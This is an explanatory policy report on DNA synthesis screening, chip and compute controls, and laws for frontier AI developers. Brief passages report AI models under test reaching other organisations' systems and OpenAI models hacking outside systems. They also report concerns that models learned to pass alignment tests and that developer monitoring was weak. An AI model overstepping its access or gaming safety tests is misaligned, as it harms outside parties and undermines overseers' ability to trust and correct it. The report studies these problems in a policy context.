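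### How companies screen orders and customers

Screening starts with software that compares the sequence in each order with a database of genetic material from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, called a sequence of concern, the company looks more closely before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The company also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidance from several bodies agrees on the main steps. A company should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. A vaccine laboratory can usually show this through its publications and its institution, so the company does not have to refuse every order that contains such a sequence.

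Software for screening sequences is cheap or free, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a check by a human reviewer cost $14.04 and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check would add about 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

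Even a small cost can discourage a company when the benefit goes to other people. The same externality leads AI firms to spend too little on safeguards. The leading DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to screen orders voluntarily, and it had 40 members from ten countries in 2025, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025). Those members are at most a fifth of the world's sellers of gene-length DNA, but they include some of the largest, and companies outside the consortium may screen too.

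### Where the law requires screening

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* divides countries into adopters, partial adopters and non-adopters. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it. The table is based on Mehta and Hopkins's comparison in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), with an updated entry for the United States.

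| Place | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | A new policy covers buyers with federal life sciences funding and takes full effect in October 2027 |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover every seller, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue; adoption is expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill would require screening, but a dispute over genetically modified organisms has stalled it |
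| China and India | No national rule, though large Chinese sellers such as BGI have joined the consortium |

The British guidance is fairly demanding, but sellers face no penalty for ignoring it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that, under the guidance, sellers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months.

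The United States issued the first national government guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In 2024 it told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. Those companies merely had to declare that they complied. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

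Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening services. NTI, an American security organisation, describes the suppliers' duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, to a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

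Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, "New American rules on synthetic DNA"). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomes the policy but criticises the 50-nucleotide limit. Shorter pieces are a harder problem because, as IFP explains, up to five times as many companies make them and each piece reveals less about what the customer is doing.

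The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. A terrorist group would not have federal funding either, so the policy affects it only if sellers choose to screen all customers. Some probably will, since handling federally funded customers separately is awkward, but NTI notes that they don't have to. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen them.

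Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers all sellers. Major American DNA companies have endorsed such legislation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Industry support is useful but not disinterested. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large sellers can bear the costs of regulation more easily than small competitors, and AI companies would pay nothing under a rule for DNA companies.

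American rules can also influence sellers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that customers in the United States buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign companies want their business. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. The rules don't have this influence on companies that can do without American customers.

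### Benchtop synthesisers

Benchtop synthesisers threaten the chokepoint because they let users make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it. If thousands of laboratories owned machines that made long sequences, there would in effect be thousands of suppliers.

The remedy is to build the screening into the machine, which moves the point of control from the sellers of DNA to the much smaller number of machine manufacturers. The new American policy does this by requiring machines bought by federally funded laboratories to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

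The policy exempts machines already in laboratories and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told journalists that people could still misuse these machines, 王 reports. For now, few are in use, and most cannot replace a commercial supplier for long sequences. Manufacturers would therefore find it much cheaper to add controls now than to refit thousands of machines later. In June 2026, IFP knew of nobody working on this problem full-time.

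### What audits have found

Suppliers have done badly in tests of their screening. In 2023 Esvelt's team at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. IFP says that a 2025 study also found many companies shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed the study's method, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies, including one that IFP contributors worked on, reached the same general conclusion. Some companies that said they screened orders did not screen them well enough.

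These tests measure whether a company ships a suspicious order, which is only one step towards a weapon. The recipients were researchers, so a company that had looked them up might reasonably have trusted them. But 36 failures out of 38 are too many to explain that way.

A study in *Science* found that screening software missed some dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned, and developers have since updated the software to address this. Researchers tested a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way and found that the proteins did not reliably keep their function, so a sequence that escapes detection may also fail to work. IFP considers redesigned sequences a less urgent problem than companies that do not screen at all, but expects the problem to become more serious as AI improves.

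Because self-declaration is weak, the new policy has NIST test both the screening services and the suppliers. In November, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### Chips and rented computing power

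Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so the United States can restrict the supply. But developers can rent chips in other countries instead of importing them, as Chinese AI companies have done with Nvidia chips.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such rentals by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI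 exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

Both measures mainly address rivalry between states and do very little directly about small groups. The American rule depends on the customer's nationality and on a large volume of computing, so it would not affect a Nigerian insurgent or an American extremist with a subscription. The Chinese draft does not cover the two easiest ways for a violent group to get AI: access through websites and apps, and technology that open-source releases have already made public.

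The American rule could still affect small groups indirectly. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower releases would give defenders longer to prepare before anyone could download the next model. But the delay would not affect models that are already public, and another developer could publish an equivalent first.

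### Asking cloud companies to verify their customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, much as banks verify account holders. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

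Such a scheme could reveal a secret effort to train a frontier model, but a small group is far more likely to run a model that someone else trained. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Running the model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A group that asked the model 1,000 questions a day, at 10,000 tokens each, would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a day. At that rate, it would take the group more than 8,000 years to match the computation used in training.

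A threshold low enough to catch this group would also catch a great many ordinary businesses. The cloud company could not easily pick out the group either, because a rental contract shows only how many chips the customer wants and for how long, whereas a DNA order includes the sequence. To learn more, the company would have to inspect private data. The group could also avoid renting by running a smaller model on its own computer.

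Verification would still have some value. If an attacker rented a server to run an open-weight model, a record of who paid for the server could help the police afterwards. Verification would also make very large misuse easier to notice, such as a criminal group running thousands of AI agents at once. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can see the requests and is better placed than a cloud provider to act on them.

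### Suppliers that do not screen

If 80 per cent of 200 DNA sellers screened their orders, 40 would not, and a buyer might need only one of them. Those 40 could also win the orders that the others refuse, so the market can reward companies for being careless. The same problem arises with countries, because a seller can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

IFP replies that screening can work without stopping every order, because it also deters buyers and alerts the police. To see why deterrence and alerts matter, suppose that a buyer chooses companies at random, without knowing which ones screen, and that those that screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders. The table uses invented numbers to show the buyer's chance of eventually getting the DNA.

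| Companies that screen | Every refused buyer tries again | Half are arrested or give up after each refusal | All are arrested or give up after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |

Refusals alone achieve nothing against a buyer who can keep trying at no risk. They protect the public only if they might lead to an arrest or persuade the buyer to stop, so reporting suspicious orders matters as much as declining them. Each increase in coverage also helps more than the last. In the middle column, going from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the buyer's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while going from 70 to 80 per cent lowers it by about 10. In IFP's more detailed model, patchy screening likewise achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of companies screen.

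IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison has limits, because IFP's own model implies that 2 per cent coverage would be nearly useless for DNA. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a terrorist group may need only a few deliveries.

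Deterrence also depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen, so IFP opposes public lists of companies that do. But federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers they may use, so the American health department will publish a list of approved ones, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Companies missing from the list may still screen, so some uncertainty remains. A law covering every seller would largely remove the conflict, because buyers would have to assume that any company in the country might report them.

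Even fanatics can be deterred, because they want their project to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo halted its biological work from 1990 until 1992 because it expected a police raid. But a report about a suspicious DNA order would be useless if nobody followed it up.

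## National rules for the firms that develop advanced AI

Controls on DNA and chips do little about a company that already has the hardware and a powerful model. A government can constrain such a company through voluntary promises, disclosure duties or safety standards. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no legal penalty of its own. Under a disclosure duty, the company must publish or report facts, such as test results, but can still decide whether to release the model. Under a safety standard, the company must meet a certain level of safety, and an authority can punish it for falling short or keep its product off the market.

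Some laws combine these approaches. When a law requires a company to publish a safety policy and follow it, the company writes the standard and the state enforces it. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Kind | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Standard | Firms that put such a model on the EU market; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training calculations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | European Commission; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
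| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow one's own policy | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ training calculations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety policy and reports on new models, report serious incidents | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
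| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| China's measures on generative AI | Standard | Services for the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size | Follow content rules; some services must also pass a security assessment and register | Cyberspace Administration of China; suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

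### Europe

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not define how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

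Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The amount of computation is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor measure of danger and becomes a worse one over time. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fall below the European threshold within four years. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

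### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must publish and follow a policy for managing such risks, and they must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

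The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A firm with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion under the European rules, but a $1 million Californian fine would be 0.002 per cent of its revenue. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the firm's own reports as evidence, would probably cost it more.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

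### Washington's bills, order and accord

No federal law had displaced these state laws by early December 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can set them aside. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June. Its sponsors later revised the proposal as the FRONTIER Act, which would displace less state law and has stronger auditing provisions.

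Anthropic circulated its own variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

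The federal government has meanwhile acted without new legislation. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, sets out a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector". According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order gives the government up to 30 days with certain models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed it to write a law (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot judge whether the government is looking for the right dangers.

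On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test reached other organisations' systems. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) lists four cases involving Anthropic's models and others at Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment.

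The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

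Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, Stan notes. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord has the advantage of speed, since the companies went from signatures to dated commitments in about ten weeks, whereas more than four years passed between the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act and the first duties for general-purpose models. A promise can also acquire some legal force, because a company that falsely told customers or investors it had kept its word could face a claim for deception.

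### China

China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before offering a public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. This requirement is the closest any of these countries comes to licensing AI models.

The tests mostly reflect the government's concern with political and social content. A chatbot that handles forbidden political topics correctly could pass them and still help someone plan an attack. A separate national framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control over AI but is not binding. The measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

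### Five cases

The next table shows how the rules apply to five situations in which a dangerous capability could develop or spread. "Foreign" means foreign to Europe and the United States, and the foreign firm in the table is a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

| Situation | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House accord | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large firm keeps its strongest model for internal use | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it signed | No |
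| A small firm stays below the thresholds | Basic documentation at most | No | No | Yes, if it serves the public |
| A foreign firm publishes weights | Yes, above the threshold, but hard to enforce | Unclear | No | Its chatbot in China, but not clearly the weights |
| A user alters a published model | Very rarely | No | No | Only if the user offers it to the public |
| A thief copies a firm's model | The firm must protect the model and report serious incidents | The firm must have a security policy; it must report a theft only if someone is hurt | Indirectly, through internal controls | General cybersecurity law |

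California deals best with companies' internal use of their models. A large developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The public does not see these summaries, and much of the law's effect depends on what the company has promised in its own policy. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker policy for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models.

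The European duties apply when a firm puts a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a firm uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a secret model that a firm uses to design its next one. The incidents before the accord happened during testing, which suggests that duties triggered by market release come too late for some dangers.

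Exempting small firms makes sense for ordinary chatbots, which seldom approach the most capable models, but less sense for specialised biological tools. A small team can train one with far less computation than either threshold, and many such tools with potential for misuse are already fully open.

The main difficulty with foreign publishers is enforcement. The AI Act excuses many open models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so a large enough Moonshot model available in Europe would face the full duties. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw the model but could not recall copies already downloaded, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company without European assets. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign developers, but California would have to show that its courts had jurisdiction. Moonshot has not signed the White House accord, whose six signatories are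 all American.

Someone who alters a published model almost never becomes a regulated developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, the limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Training a trillion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens, which could be enough to weaken its safeguards, takes about 6 × 10²⁰, nearly 28,000 times less than the limit. A lower limit would cover thousands of harmless hobbyists and researchers. It would be more practical to require the original developer to test, before publishing the weights, how easily users can remove the safeguards.

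Rules for developers can make model weights harder to steal, but only criminal law applies to the thief. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. But it counts a theft as a critical incident only when it leads to death or injury, by which time a warning may be of little use. Requiring developers to report every theft confidentially would give the police and other companies time to prepare.

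### What outside review can establish

The accord and the American bills rely heavily on auditors. But auditors deciding whether an AI model is safe have no equivalent of the settled rules that financial auditors use to compare a company's accounts with bank records.

An outside group can review a developer's internal risk report, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept their conclusions.

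Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause such a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

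A reviewer can find gaps in an argument and check a public document against a private one, but neither task establishes that a model is safe. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities also no longer holds once the company builds a more capable one. The report covered models as of 15 July, and the review appeared 97 days later, after Anthropic had released newer ones.

Better access also helped METR assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. After seeing extensive private data for the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had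 plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its report lists a recent update to it.

The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Concern about speeding up the race is a legitimate reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

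Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from law. METR's published criticism, most of which came after Gyges wrote, is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic does. It does not address his point about authority, because METR cannot make Anthropic fix the problems it reports.

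Even a fully independent auditor would face another problem. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can more reliably check plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its weights or reported an incident. The auditors due by 31 December will be most useful if their contracts cover such facts and let them publish their findings.

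### Licensing, disclosure or restraint

Supporters of licensing want developers to get permission before they train or release the most dangerous models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Licensing is the only one of these approaches designed to stop a dangerous release before it happens. That matters most for a catastrophe, because no fine can undo the damage and no company could pay for it. Governments already require licences for nuclear reactors and approval for new medicines, even though these requirements delay useful products.

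But licensing depends on reliable tests. Drug trials measure whether patients recover, whereas nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an AI model will make terrorism worse or escape control. Without one, officials could approve a dangerous model, or reject safe ones to protect themselves from blame. China's example also suggests that a licensing authority will test for what its government cares about, which may not be public safety. And a national licence does not stop a foreign developer from publishing an equivalent model.

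The argument for disclosure with liability is that if nobody knows the right standard, companies should publish their evidence and pay for the harm they cause, so that researchers, courts and competitors can learn which precautions work. Cotra's argument supports the disclosure part, since she thinks standards cannot develop while outsiders have to rely on judgements they cannot examine. Disclosure also places little burden on firms and leaves them free to experiment.

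The main weakness of disclosure rules is that a company can publish a frank account of a serious risk and still release the model. Liability is supposed to deter that, but victims would struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, and a firm's assets limit what they could recover. The company may also have the best reasons to withhold the most important evidence, as Anthropic's redactions show.

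Advocates of light regulation fear that rules would entrench large firms and slow research. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales but 20 per cent at one with $50 million. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors, and a university laboratory might abandon useful work. Rules written too early could also lock in bad tests. Revenue thresholds address part of this concern. SB 53, for example, reserves its full duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But thresholds do not help a growing firm just above the line, and they do not close the gap in coverage of small biological tools.

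Firms bear only part of the harm they cause, so they have too little reason to police themselves. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies can also rewrite their promises. One of Calvin's complaints is that a new version of Anthropic's main safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replies that a company needs flexibility, and that Anthropic's costly decisions, such as strict biological safeguards, outweigh its mistakes. He may be right about Anthropic, but the public still needs protection from companies with worse intentions.

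These positions conflict less if each applies to a different group of models. A government could leave small general-purpose developers alone, require the largest firms to disclose their evidence and admit outside reviewers, and keep the power to block a release for the few dangers it can test for. Help with known biological weapons is the best candidate for that power, because researchers can compare what people achieve with and without a model. But the models had changed by the time the 2025 laboratory trial reported its results, so a licensing authority would need faster tests or would have to make companies wait.
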